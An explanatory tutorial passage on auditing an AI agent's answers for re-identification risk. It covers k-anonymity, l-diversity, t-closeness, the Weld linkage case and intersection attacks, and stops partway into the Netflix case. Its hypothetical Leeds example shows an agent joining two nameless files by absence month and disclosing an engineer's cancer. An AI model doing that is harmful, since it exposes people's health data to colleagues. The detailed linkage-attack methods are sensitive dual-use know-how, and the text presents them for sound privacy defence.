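# Auditing an AI agent's answers for re-identification risk with k-anonymity and linkage analysis

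## Quasi-identifiers, linkage attacks and the answer to be audited

Re-identification means linking a real person to a record or description with the names removed. It works because a combination of ordinary facts can fit far fewer people than each fact alone. Thousands of people share a birth date and thousands share a postcode, but only a handful may share both. Hospitals, insurers and statistical offices face this risk whenever they release files about individuals, and most of the theory was developed for such files. Its best-known product is k-anonymity, which *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (Samarati and Sweeney, 1998) set out. A table is k-anonymous when every record in it shares its identifying details with at least k − 1 others.

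AI agents raise the same problem outside tables. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as databases, calendars or web search. Its *connected sources* are the data sources it can read during a task. The *trace* is the record of its tool calls, what they returned, and any reasoning it wrote down. The *final answer* is the text it gives at the end. The *recipient* is whoever reads that text, with whatever they already know and whatever tools they have. An agent with access to two files that contain no names can combine a detail from each in a sentence that may identify a person whom neither file would identify alone. An audit of the final answer tries to catch this before the recipient reads it.

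### What counts as identifying

A *direct identifier* is a value that identifies a person by itself, such as a name or an email address. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, describes how organisations commonly deleted only these identifiers, assuming that data that looked anonymous were anonymous.

The remaining attributes are *quasi-identifiers*, which do not identify a person alone but can do so in combination, such as birth date and postcode. Sweeney, who took the word from Dalenius, used it for the whole combination. Later writers, including Desfontaines in *k-anonymity, the parent of all privacy definitions*, use it for each attribute, which is simpler. Desfontaines also notes that there is no universal list of quasi-identifiers. An attribute qualifies if the person trying to identify someone could find out its values. For example, a stranger couldn't use the month an employee went on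 sick leave to identify them, but colleagues at the next desk could, because they already know it.

*Auxiliary data* is anything the recipient knows or can obtain besides the released data. It may be spread across several sources. A *linkage attack* is re-identification by matching attributes that appear both in data without names and in data with names. Samarati and Sweeney count an attribute as part of the quasi-identifier if it appears in an outside table or in any possible join of outside tables. They assume that the data holder can list all such attributes, but they call this assumption "not trivial" and concede that a holder cannot always know what each recipient knows.

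That list is even harder to draw up for free text, such as an agent's final answer. *Three Computational Systems for Disclosing Medical Data in the Year 1999* (Sweeney, 1998) reports that a program called Scrub found 99 to 100 percent of the personally identifying references in more than 3,000 letters between physicians, while a plain search-and-replace found 30 to 60 percent. Sweeney still would not call the output anonymous, because the sequence of events in a letter can identify the patient even after every name is removed. One of her examples is a man who developed Hodgkin's disease while serving as US ambassador to England. That description contains no direct identifier, but anyone with a list of ambassadors could use it to narrow down who the patient was.

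*Attribute disclosure* means learning a sensitive fact about a person, whether or not one of their records is singled out. It is a different harm from re-identification. Desfontaines separates the two with the example of a public voter file, in which anyone can identify the person in each row because the names are printed, and this harms no one. In a medical file, the harm comes from the diagnosis attached to the row. The same harm can occur without matching anyone to a record. For example, a reader who learned that every engineer in an office had made a cancer claim would know each engineer's diagnosis.

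### Governor Weld's hospital records

The standard example of a linkage attack dates from 1997. The Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts, which bought health insurance for state employees, held a file on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred attributes for each medical encounter. The file had no names, but it included ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and gender. The commission believed the data was anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry.

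Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid twenty dollars for the voter registration list of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The list gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and gender. The insurance file also contained the last three, so anyone could match records between the two. The state's governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge and was in the insurance file. Six people on the voter list had his birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his five-digit ZIP code. A row in the insurance file with the same three values therefore appeared to be his, and it listed diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. Hayes (2014), in a column for *American Scientist*, reports that Weld confirmed the records were his.

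Desfontaines lists four conditions that made this attack possible. The hospital data held details that distinguished records; a second source gave the target's values for those details; the target was in both sources; and the target's combination of values was unique in both. The attack fails if any one of these conditions is missing. The commission did not control the voter list or who was on it, but it could have coarsened the details in the hospital data until several people shared each combination, which is the idea behind k-anonymity.

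### How many people are unique

The Weld case involved only one person, a governor, but *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated that 87 percent of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people, had a combination of five-digit ZIP code, gender and full date of birth that was likely unique to them.

Sweeney derived this famous number from 1990 census summaries, which gave head counts by age band but no birth dates. For each ZIP code and each of eight age bands, she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of birth date and gender. For example, people aged 19 to 24 have 365 days × 2 genders × 6 years = 4,380 possible combinations. If 4,380 or fewer people in that age band lived in a ZIP code, she counted all of them as likely unique, and if more did, she counted none.

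That rule overestimates uniqueness in most places. If 4,000 people are spread at random over 4,380 values, only about 40 percent will have a value to themselves, yet the rule counts all 4,000 as unique. For a band slightly over the limit, the rule underestimates uniqueness, since some of those residents are unique too. Sweeney's own project runs a website, *How unique am I?*, which now gives the estimate as "at most 87 percent".

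Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated Sweeney's estimate using probabilities instead of a cut-off. Suppose n people of the same gender and birth year live in one ZIP code, and births are spread evenly over the year. Each person then has a (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹ chance of sharing a birthday with none of the others. Adding up these chances over the country, Golle found that 61 percent of people were unique in 1990 and 63 percent in 2000. He could not explain why Sweeney's figure was higher, at 87 percent, because he lacked the details of her procedure, but he suspected the coarse age groups in the 1990 data. Her cut-off rule probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

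Even the lower figure means that three ordinary facts single out most Americans. Golle also found that this share falls quickly when the facts are less precise. With month and year of birth in place of the full date, 4.2 percent of people are unique within their ZIP code and gender, and with only the year, 0.2 percent are. With the full date but county in place of ZIP code, 14.8 percent are unique.

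The size of the area matters as much as the precision of the date. *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics* finds higher uniqueness in Canada than these US studies find in the United States. It attributes the difference to postal codes, which have a median of 19 people in Canada, compared with 2,696 for five-digit US ZIP codes. A postcode therefore narrows down someone's identity much more in some countries than in others. Similarly, a year of birth or a year of joining helps little in identifying someone in a city, but helps a great deal in a small office.

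### Unique on the list, unique in the city

The voter list alone could not prove that the hospital record was Weld's. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) compares the list with the census and finds that the list held 54,805 names, while about 99,435 people lived in Cambridge. Some of the missing were children, but about 31,000 of the city's 88,000 adults were not on it either. Any unregistered man with Weld's ZIP code and birthday would have matched the hospital record equally well without appearing on the list. To be certain of a match, an attacker needs a complete and accurate register of everyone who might fit. Barth-Jones calls the belief that such a register is usually available "the myth of the perfect population register".

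The confusion affected how the US health department used Sweeney's 1998 figures. Her paper reports that 69 percent of the people on the Cambridge voter list were unique by birth date and five-digit ZIP code, and 97 percent by birth date and full nine-digit ZIP code. These percentages apply only to people on the list. When the department proposed new privacy rules in 1999, it cited the 97 percent as the proportion of individuals in a Cambridge database who could be "identified with certainty". Krzyzanowski and Manson (2022), in *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, agree with Barth-Jones that uniqueness among registered voters does not establish uniqueness among residents.

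The gap left doubt about Weld's own identification. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in his ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculated a 62 percent chance that none of the others shared his birthday, and concluded that the voter list alone left a better than one-in-three chance of error. In his account, the identification depended mainly on news coverage. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony on 18 May 1996. Local television repeatedly showed footage of the collapse, and newspapers named the hospital and reported the tests, the discharge the next day and the diagnosis of influenza. Someone who knew those facts could have found the record without buying a voter list.

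The logic of the objection is sound, but 62 percent is too low. That figure includes every other man aged 50 as a possible match, but the registered men could be excluded because their birth dates were on the list and none in that ZIP code matched Weld's. Only unregistered men could still cause a mistake. If men of 50 were missing from the list at the same rate as other adults, about 35 percent, then about 61 were unregistered, and the chance that none of them had Weld's birthday was (364/365)⁶¹, or about 85 percent.

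Being unique is also a stricter condition than being correctly matched. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, keep the two apart. Let p be the probability that a random member of the population has a given set of attributes, and n the size of the population. The chance that a person with those attributes is the only one is

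ξ = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

and the chance that a match to that person is correct is

κ = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np).

The second probability, κ, is always at least as large as the first, ξ, because an attacker who faces two indistinguishable candidates still guesses right half the time. For a man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code, Rocher and colleagues estimate ξ at 58 percent and κ at 77 percent. Their model, like Barth-Jones's calculation, doesn't account for the candidates the voter list had ruled out. Applying their formula for κ to Weld and the 61 unregistered men gives about 92 percent, provided each of the 62 was equally likely to be in the insurance file.

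Recording more attributes about each person reduces doubt about a match much faster than using a better register does. Rocher and colleagues find that if the file had also recorded that Weld had five children, the match would have been 99.8 percent likely to be right. They estimate that an attacker with 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset, however incomplete.

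The Personal Genome Project, where volunteers post their own genetic and medical data publicly, also allowed a direct test. Hayes describes how Sweeney and two colleagues took 579 profiles that gave gender, ZIP code and birth date, and matched 130 of them to unique entries in voter lists. The project's administrators confirmed that at least 121 of those names (93 percent) were correct. *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name*, by Sweeney, Abu and Winn, puts the accuracy at 84 to 97 percent for all the names they supplied, including some found inside attached documents. Incomplete lists did produce wrong names, but not many. By contrast, Barth-Jones cites a government exercise on about 15,000 hospital records under the US privacy rule, which cuts birth dates to the year and ZIP codes to three digits. A team using an expensive commercial database correctly matched two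 people. Coarsening the details protected patients far more than gaps in the attackers' register did.

Whether 92 percent, or 62, counts as identifying somebody depends on what is at stake. Hayes observes that nobody should go to prison because of a match to three facts, but that when an organisation has promised confidentiality, even a tentative identification breaks the promise. Krzyzanowski and Manson add that an attacker usually starts with a person and looks for their record. Such an attacker, who could be a colleague or line manager, often already knows that the target votes, where they work and who insures them, which removes much of the uncertainty that protects a random stranger.

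### A question about costs in Leeds

Take an office in Leeds with 12 staff. The company has a directory that lists everyone by name, with their role and the year they joined, and any employee can open it. Counted up, it looks like this:

| Role | Joined 2019 | Joined 2021 | Joined 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Analysts | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Support staff | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
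| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Two other files contain no names. The health insurer's claims file has one row per person, with role, claim type and month of absence. The leave file has year joined and month of absence. Only one absence began in March.

The office manager, who cannot open the claims file or the leave file, asks the company's AI agent why health costs rose this year. Neither file contains names. The agent queries the claims file and finds a single large claim, for cancer, made by an engineer who has been absent since March. It then queries the leave file for March and gets one row, for somebody who joined in 2019. It replies that the increase is explained by one cancer claim from an engineer who joined in 2019 and has been away since March.

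The manager opens the directory and sees that twelve people work in the office, four of them are engineers, and only one of those four joined in 2019. The manager can now match the diagnosis to that engineer's name.

The manager could not have identified the person by combining the directory with only one of the nameless files. The claims file gives the role but not the year of joining, which narrows the search to four engineers. With the leave file, which gives the year but not the role, the manager would be left with the four people who joined in 2019. Both files include the month of absence, and because only one absence began in March, the agent can use it to match the two rows to the same person. Once the agent has joined the rows, it puts the role and year in one sentence, and only one of the 12 people fits both.

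Desfontaines's four conditions all hold here, and the gap that Barth-Jones found in the Weld case has nearly closed because the directory lists everybody in the office. Barth-Jones accepts that an intruder with personal knowledge might build a near-perfect register of a small or isolated population for a limited time, and here the employer has already built one. The identification would be in doubt only if the directory were out of date, for example because it left out an engineer on a temporary contract. The manager might then attribute the cancer to the wrong colleague, which would be little better.

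Somebody who works in the office probably already knows who has been away since March, just as television viewers in Massachusetts knew when their governor went into hospital. That reader can identify the person without the directory or the words "engineer" and "2019". For them the answer amounts to attribute disclosure, because it reveals the reason for the absence.

### Inputs, a rule and a verdict

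An audit of such an answer applies a rule to stated inputs and returns a pass or a fail. The inputs always include the final answer and may include the trace and the connected sources. The auditor also has to supply a population in which to look for the person and an assumption about the recipient's auxiliary data, since no log contains either. The people in that population who fit the description form its *matching set*, and k is the size of that set. A natural rule is to fail any answer whose k is below some threshold. In the Leeds example, with the 12 staff as the population and the directory as auxiliary data, k is 1, so the answer fails any threshold above 1.

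A threshold of two would be the minimum, and it may be too low. Sweeney's 1998 paper notes that a determined recipient can visit ten candidates, telephone a hundred or write to a thousand. If an answer narrowed the field to two engineers, the manager could work out which one it was with one casual conversation. But the office is so small that a threshold of five would stop any answer from mentioning an employee's role, since each role has only four people in it.

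An audit can give a *false pass*, approving an answer from which the recipient can identify the person, or raise a *false alarm*, rejecting an answer from which the recipient cannot. An auditor who only searched the Leeds answer for names would find none and give it a false pass. So would an auditor who counted engineers from 2019 across a company of 50,000 and found several hundred. If the same text goes to an actuary at an insurer abroad, who has no access to the directory and has never met anyone in the office, the matching set still has one member. The same rule therefore still fails the answer, but this time the failure may well be a false alarm. An audit that ignores who the recipient is must return the same verdict for both recipients, and so will be wrong for one of them.

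The two errors harm different people. After a false alarm, the manager gets a vaguer explanation of the costs and the company gets less use out of its agent. A false pass permanently reveals an engineer's cancer to colleagues.

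## k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness computed on a table

The Leeds audit counted the people in an office who fit a description, whereas k-anonymity counts the rows in a table that share one. Sweeney uses the name *k-map* for a guarantee about matching people in the outside world, but she did not rely on it because a data holder cannot count those people. A hospital, for example, may know that voter lists contain birth dates, but it cannot know every value on every list. It can count the rows in its own table. If every row is about a different person and at least k rows share a description, then at least k people fit it.

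### Groups of equal rows

The definition applies to a table T with one row per person, and to a list Q of quasi-identifiers that the data holder draws up in advance. Rows with the same value for every attribute in Q form a group. Let n(r) be the size of the group that contains row r, counting r itself. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, calls this number the row's *effective anonymity*. T is k-anonymous with respect to Q if

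n(r) ≥ k for every row r in T.

A table's k is the size of its smallest group, so a single person with a unique combination of values brings it down to 1. Sweeney gives an example with 11 patients, described by race, year of birth, gender and the first four digits of their ZIP code. They fall into four groups of two and one group of three, so k = 2.

The choice of k is a matter of judgement. Cohen describes five as a common value and quotes US Department of Education guidance that statisticians treat three as the absolute minimum.

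### Reaching a chosen k

A data holder whose table does not meet the required privacy level can generalise or suppress some of the data. *Generalisation* replaces a value with a broader one. For example, a date of birth can be reduced to the month and year, then only the year, and a ZIP code can lose its last digit, then another. *Suppression* removes a value or a whole row. Unlike adding random noise, both methods leave every remaining entry true.

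Ciriani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, in *k-Anonymity*, work through an example with nine patients, described by race and ZIP code. They want k = 2 and allow at most two deleted rows. Race has one level of generalisation, "person", and ZIP code has two. That gives six possible versions of the table:

| Generalisation steps | Race | ZIP code | Rows to delete for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
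| 0 | exact | 5 digits | 6 |
| 1 | exact | 4 digits | 2 |
| 1 | "person" | 5 digits | 2 |
| 2 | exact | 3 digits | 0 |
| 2 | "person" | 4 digits | 0 |
| 3 | "person" | 3 digits | 0 |

Samarati's algorithm finds the least generalised version without checking all six versions, because a further generalisation step never increases the number of rows to delete. It starts about halfway, at one step, and finds a version that works. It then tries zero steps and finds that it would have to delete six rows, which is too many, so one step is the minimum.

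Of the two one-step versions, the one with four-digit ZIP codes deletes the table's only two white patients, while the one that replaces race with "person" keeps exact ZIP codes but makes it impossible to compare racial groups. On larger tables, finding the best version also becomes difficult. Liang and Yuan (2013), in *On the Complexity of t-Closeness Anonymization and Related Problems*, note that finding the version with the fewest blanked cells is NP-hard for any fixed k of three or more, so no known method solves every case quickly. Putting all the rows into a single group always works, but it usually blanks nearly everything.

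In *The Costs of Anonymization*, Pilgram, Meurers and colleagues (2024) measured how much information a real table lost when it was anonymized. The table covered 5,217 German patients with chronic kidney disease. They judged that six of its 70 variables could help to identify someone: age, gender, height, weight, body mass index and any history of kidney biopsy. For 98 percent of the patients, the combination of those six values was unique. They then altered the data to meet four levels of protection, the strictest of which required groups of at least 33 patients. Granularity was 87.6 percent at the mildest level and 68.2 percent at the strictest, where 100 percent means no loss. On the same scale, an entropy measure, which tracks changes in how each variable's values are distributed, was 46.2 percent at the mildest level and 25.5 percent at the strictest.

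The altered data preserved the medical findings much better. When the team used it to recalculate the results of an earlier study, the 95 percent confidence intervals overlapped with the originals by more than 96 percent on average. That average overstates how well the findings were preserved, because it includes analyses of variables that the team never altered and leaves out generalised ones such as age and weight. Still, a percentage calculated from thousands of patients can remain accurate even when the data is too coarse to support a precise statement about one patient.

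### The 1/k bound

What k buys is a limit on how often an attacker can pick the right row. Suppose the attacker knows that the target is in the table, and knows the target's values for the attributes in Q, but nothing else that would help. The attacker finds the group that fits those values. It has n rows, and one of them belongs to the target. Since all n rows look the same on Q, each is equally likely to be the right one, and the chance of a correct match is

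1/n ≤ 1/k.

*A proposed de-identification framework for a cohort of children* applies the same limit to an attacker who chooses a row first and then looks for the person it describes. At least k people fit that row, so the attacker's chance of picking the right one is at most 1/k.

The bound describes the worst case, and most people in a table are safer. Each group of n rows contributes n × 1/n = 1 to the total risk, so the average risk per row is the number of groups divided by the number of rows. When Pilgram and colleagues required groups of at least 11 and left the choice of generalisations open, the maximum risk was 9.1 percent and the average was 1.4 percent. The risk in shared data is often much higher. In 50 of the 70 clinical trial datasets in *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets*, every record had a risk above 10 percent for an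 attacker of this kind, so every group had fewer than ten rows.

The derivation assumes that each patient has only one row and that Q is complete. If one patient can have several rows, a group of five rows may contain only one person. If Q leaves out something the attacker knows, the rows no longer look the same to that attacker, and Sweeney's guarantee against linking does not hold.

The attacker must also learn nothing from the way the data holder produced the table. k-anonymity restricts only the finished table. Cohen points out that a contrived method could satisfy it and still reveal everything, for example by encoding the hidden values in the order of the rows.

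Ordinary anonymisation methods can also leak information. In one of Cohen's examples, neither of two people is rich, and only one is old. To make their rows match, a program blanks the "old" entry in both. Anyone who knows the program blanks only what it must can infer that the entries differed, because it would otherwise have kept them. Cohen proves that methods which use fixed hierarchies and avoid unnecessary generalisation are vulnerable to such attacks, even when Q contains every attribute in the table.

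### Learning the diagnosis without finding the row

Even where the bound holds, an attacker may learn the sensitive fact. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, show this with an invented hospital table of 12 patients. It has three groups of four, so k = 4:

| ZIP code | Age | Conditions of the four patients |
|---|---|---|
| 130** | under 30 | heart disease, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
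| 1485* | 40 or over | cancer, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| 130** | 30 to 39 | cancer, cancer, cancer, cancer |

Alice knows that her neighbour Bob is in the hospital, that he is 31 and that he lives in ZIP code 13053. His row must be one of the last four, and all four patients have cancer. Alice therefore learns that Bob has cancer, even though she has only a one-in-four chance of picking his row. This is the *homogeneity attack*, which results in attribute disclosure without re-identifying a record.

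Everyone in a k-anonymous group can share the same diagnosis by chance. Machanavajjhala and colleagues give the example of 60,000 people with three equally common diagnoses, divided into groups of five. The probability that all five people in a group share a diagnosis is 3 × (1/3)⁵ = 1/81. This would happen in about 148 of the 12,000 groups, revealing the diagnoses of about 740 people.

In the *background-knowledge attack*, the group contains more than one sensitive value, but the attacker can rule some out. Alice's pen-friend Umeko is 21, Japanese and lives in ZIP code 13068, so she belongs to the group with two cases of heart disease and two of viral infection. Alice knows that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people and concludes that Umeko almost certainly has a viral infection.

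### Three forms of l-diversity

*l-diversity* requires every group to contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute, the one the data holder wants to keep secret. The simplest version, *distinct* l-diversity, requires at least l different values in each group. A group with 99 cancer patients and one flu patient satisfies it for l = 2, although anyone in that group almost certainly has cancer.

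*Entropy* l-diversity takes the proportions into account. If p(s) is the share of a group's rows with sensitive value s, every group must satisfy

−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log l.

The left-hand side is the group's entropy, which is highest when all its values are equally common. A group with l equally common values has an entropy of log l, and a group with unevenly distributed values must have more than l of them to reach it. For example, a group of four with two cases of cancer, one of heart disease and one viral infection has three distinct values, but its entropy is about log 2.8, so it counts as 2.8-diverse.

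*Recursive* (c, l)-diversity limits the most common value directly. Sort the number of times each value appears in a group from largest to smallest, as r₁, r₂, …, rₘ. For a constant c that the data holder chooses, every group must satisfy

r₁ < c(rₗ + rₗ₊₁ + … + rₘ).

With l = 2, the most common value must appear less than c times as often as all the others together. With a higher l, this must remain true after an attacker has ruled out the l − 2 next most common values. The group of four above has counts of 2, 1 and 1, so it meets the condition for l = 3 if c is greater than 2.

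Machanavajjhala and colleagues regroup the hospital table so that each group of four contains all three conditions. Bob's group now has two cancer patients, so Alice can no longer be sure about him. She can still rule out heart disease for Umeko, which leaves two cancers and one viral infection, so she would wrongly think cancer twice as likely as a viral infection. Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) note in *t-Closeness* that such a false belief can harm somebody just as a true one can.

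The main argument for l-diversity is that the data holder doesn't have to know what the attacker knows. To be certain of a patient's diagnosis, an attacker has to rule out l − 1 alternatives, and a larger l makes that harder whatever the attacker knows. But one fact can rule out several alternatives at once. For example, learning that a patient is a man rules out every complication of pregnancy.

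Tables with two sensitive attributes have a similar problem. Machanavajjhala and colleagues describe a group of four people with the value pairs (s₁, v₁), (s₁, v₂), (s₂, v₃) and (s₃, v₃). Each attribute has three different values, so the group is 3-diverse on either one. Yet anyone who learns that a member's first value is not s₁ can conclude that the second is v₃. An auditor can address this by treating each sensitive attribute as a quasi-identifier when checking the other, which requires larger groups.

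Some tables cannot meet the stricter forms of l-diversity. If 90 percent of a clinic's patients have heart problems, at least one group must have a share that high, however the data holder groups the rows. No version of the table satisfies the recursive form with c below 9. The protection may be unnecessary here, since people already know why patients visit a heart clinic.

### Skewness and similarity

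Li and colleagues show that diversity within a group can also be misleading. In their example, 10,000 people are tested for a virus and 1 percent are positive. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results satisfies every form of 2-diversity, but it raises the estimated chance that a member is positive from 1 percent to 50 percent. A group with 49 positives and one negative has the same diversity as a group with one positive and 49 negatives, although the estimated chance is 98 percent in the first group and 2 percent in the second. Li and colleagues call this the *skewness attack*.

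The *similarity attack* uses values that are distinct but similar in meaning. If the three people in a group have a gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, the group is 3-diverse, yet a reader who knows that Bob is in it learns that he has a stomach disease. Likewise, salaries of $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 are distinct but all reveal low pay.

Li and colleagues measured how common this is using 30,162 records from US census data. They divided the 14 occupations in the records into three families of similar jobs. Of the 21 minimally generalised tables that satisfied entropy 2-diversity, 13 had at least one group with jobs from only one family, and in one table this revealed the job family of 916 people. Of 26 tables that satisfied recursive (4, 4)-diversity, 17 had the same problem.

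### The distance condition in t-closeness

*t-closeness* compares each group with the whole table. Li and colleagues reason that anyone who publishes a table has already decided to reveal the overall distribution of its sensitive attribute, such as the share of patients with each disease. What needs limiting is the extra information that a reader gains by placing a person in a group. If P is the distribution of the sensitive attribute in a group and W is its distribution in the whole table, every group must satisfy

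D(P, W) ≤ t,

where D measures the distance between the two distributions. Li and colleagues use the *earth mover's distance*, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work means the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves, on a scale where the two most distant values are 1 apart. For categories that are all equally different from one another, this comes to

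D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − wᵢ|.

For m values in order, such as salaries, probability has to pass through the values in between, and

D = (1/(m − 1)) Σ |(p₁ − w₁) + … + (pᵢ − wᵢ)|, summed over i from 1 to m − 1.

Suppose a table has nine people, each with a different salary from $3,000 to $11,000. A group with the three lowest salaries is at a distance of 0.375 from the whole table. A group with salaries of $6,000, $8,000 and $11,000 is at a distance of 0.167, because its salaries are more spread out. Both groups have three distinct values, so their l-diversity is the same. For diseases, the distances can come from a hierarchy in which flu is closer to bronchitis than to stomach cancer.

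t is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that a distance of 0.1 can mean the chance of a disease rises from 1 to 11 percent or from 40 to 50 percent, though the first rise multiplies the risk by eleven. They also say that t-closeness does not prevent re-identification, so a data holder may want to require k-anonymity as well.

Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas (2015), in *From t-Closeness to Differential Privacy and Vice Versa in Data Anonymization*, note that t-closeness gives no protection against someone who knows every record except one. That assumption is extreme for a census but less so for an office of 12.

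These authors also expect t-closeness to make data much less useful, while Li and colleagues found little loss at t = 0.2. But Li and colleagues measured quality by group size, which doesn't show how well the table preserves the link between, say, age and disease. Researchers often want to study that link, and a small t weakens it by design.

### The Leeds files

The claims file from the Leeds office has 12 rows. Take role as the only quasi-identifier and claim type as the sensitive attribute:

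| Role | Claim types, one per person |
|---|---|
| Engineers | cancer, dental, physiotherapy, eye test |
| Analysts | asthma, dental, physiotherapy, eye test |
| Support staff | asthma, dental, physiotherapy, eye test |

Each role forms a group of four rows, so k = 4. Each group has four different claim types, so distinct l = 4. The four types are equally common, so each group's entropy is log 4 and entropy l is also 4. The recursive condition for l = 4 holds for any c greater than 1.

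t-closeness compares the engineers' claims with those of the whole office. Cancer makes up 1/4 of the engineers' claims and 1/12 of all claims, while asthma makes up none of theirs and 2/12 of all claims. The other three types have the same share in both. Treating all claim types as equally different from one another gives D = ½(2/12 + 2/12) = 1/6, or about 0.17. D is 1/12 for each of the other two groups. The file therefore meets the threshold of 0.2 but not the stricter 0.15 that Li and colleagues also tried. Someone who knows only that a colleague is an engineer would estimate a 1/4 chance that this colleague made the cancer claim, instead of 1/12.

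The leave file has four people for each year of joining, so grouping it by that attribute also gives k = 4.

These results depend on leaving the month of absence out of Q. Only one absence began in March, so adding the month to Q lowers k to 1 in both files. Adding claim type also lowers k to 1 in the claims file. The variety of claim types that gives the file l = 4 also lets anyone who knows which engineer had physiotherapy pick out that person's row. Cohen notes that l-diversity and t-closeness reduce to k-anonymity when Q includes every attribute. With every attribute in Q, the claims file has k = 1.

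### What the definitions quantify over

All three measures are computed only from one table, the list Q and, for l-diversity and t-closeness, a sensitive attribute. The data holder's choice of Q is the only input that reflects the world outside the table. With Q fixed, the claims file has k = 4 whether its reader is the office manager or an actuary abroad, and whether or not the company has a staff directory.

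The calculation for the claims file also excludes the leave file, so it doesn't show that March appears in both. It can't be used to assess a sentence that draws on both files. Even if each file has k = 4, the agent's phrase "an engineer who joined in 2019" could fit one person or as many as four.

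## How the guarantees fail when files are combined or the recipient knows more

k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness each describe a single file, but most people appear in many. A hospital that groups its patients carefully has no control over what another hospital publishes about the same patients, or over what their employers know.

### The intersection attack

*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) illustrates the problem with two invented hospitals in one city. Both publish discharge records that omit names and generalise ages and ZIP codes but give exact diagnoses. The first hospital's table has k = 4 and the second's has k = 6.

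Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and recently visited both hospitals. These facts place her in one group in each table:

| Table | Alice's group | Conditions in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 4 patients under 30 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (2) |
| Second hospital | 6 patients under 35 | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (2), cancer (2) |

From the first table alone, the employer would put the chance that Alice has AIDS at one in four, and from the second alone, at one in six. But AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups, so if she visited both hospitals for the same illness, that illness must be AIDS.

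The same method works with any number of files. In each file i, the attacker finds the target's group and lists the different sensitive values in it, Sᵢ. The target's own value must be on every list, so the remaining candidates are

S = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.

If the attacker has no reason to prefer one candidate over another, the chance of guessing correctly is 1/|S|.

This works only if the files give exact sensitive values and the attacker can tell which group the target is in. Finding the group is easy when a file states age ranges and ZIP codes. Some methods give each group's average instead of ranges, but Ganta and colleagues still found the right group about 70 percent of the time by picking the nearest average.

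The attacker must also know that the target is in every file. Powar and Beresford point out in *SoK*, a review of 94 attacks on datasets, that this was public knowledge in Governor Weld's case. News of his hospital stay showed that he was in the insurance file, and photographs of him voting showed that he was on the voter list.

Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two sets of census records. One was Adult, the 30,162 records that Li and colleagues also used, and the other was a larger set called IPUMS. From each set they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples separately, and tried to learn the occupations of those 5,000 people. With k = 5 in both samples, the results were:

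| | Adult | IPUMS |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the full set | 30,162 | 70,187 |
| Possible occupations | 14 | 247 |
| People whose exact occupation the attack revealed | about 12% | about 60% |
| People with four or fewer occupations left | over 60% | about 95% |

The Adult records were safer because a large group can easily contain most of the 14 occupations, so comparing two groups rules out very little. How evenly the values are spread also matters. When Ganta and colleagues used industry as the sensitive attribute instead of occupation, the attack ruled out more candidates, even though IPUMS has fewer industries (145) than occupations. The industries had slightly higher entropy, meaning they were spread more evenly relative to their number. A larger k reduced the damage. Adding a third or fourth file made the attack much more successful when k was small, but hardly changed the results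 when k was large.

l-diversity and t-closeness reduced the number of breaches but still left many people exposed. Two lists can each be diverse and have only one value in common. The extra protection was also expensive. In IPUMS with k = 10, the average group had 45 people. Requiring l = 5 as well raised that to about 450, and requiring t = 0.4 raised it to almost 1,300. Larger groups make the attack harder under any definition, so they probably account for much of the improvement. An office of 12 does not have that option.

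Ganta and colleagues do not call this a flaw in the three measures, which were designed for a single release. But an agent with several connected sources has more than one file about the same people.

### Joining the Leeds files

The two Leeds files, each with k = 4, are open to the same attack because both list the month each absence began.

Suppose the engineers' absences began in March, May, July and October, and the absences of the four people who joined in 2019 began in March, June, August and November. Someone with both files and the staff directory could look up the engineer who joined in 2019 and compare the two lists. Only March is on both lists, so that engineer's absence began in March. The March row in the claims file shows cancer.

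The agent did the opposite and used the month to join the two March rows. If all 12 absences began in different months, it could join every row this way. Six of the 12 staff would then have a unique combination of role and year, and the other six would each share theirs with one colleague.

The month connects the two files, although it is not a quasi-identifier in either. The office manager cannot look up when each colleague was absent, and a data holder would normally class absences as sensitive. An attribute can link two files without appearing in any public register, as long as it appears in both files and the same agent can read them.

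An auditor could address this by treating every attribute that two connected sources share as a quasi-identifier. The month would then count as one, but including it lowers k to 1, so the agent could not use either file under any threshold above 1.

### The Netflix attack

In some data, quasi-identifiers can't be sensibly separated from sensitive attributes. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It replaced the subscribers' names with numbers but kept the date of each rating.

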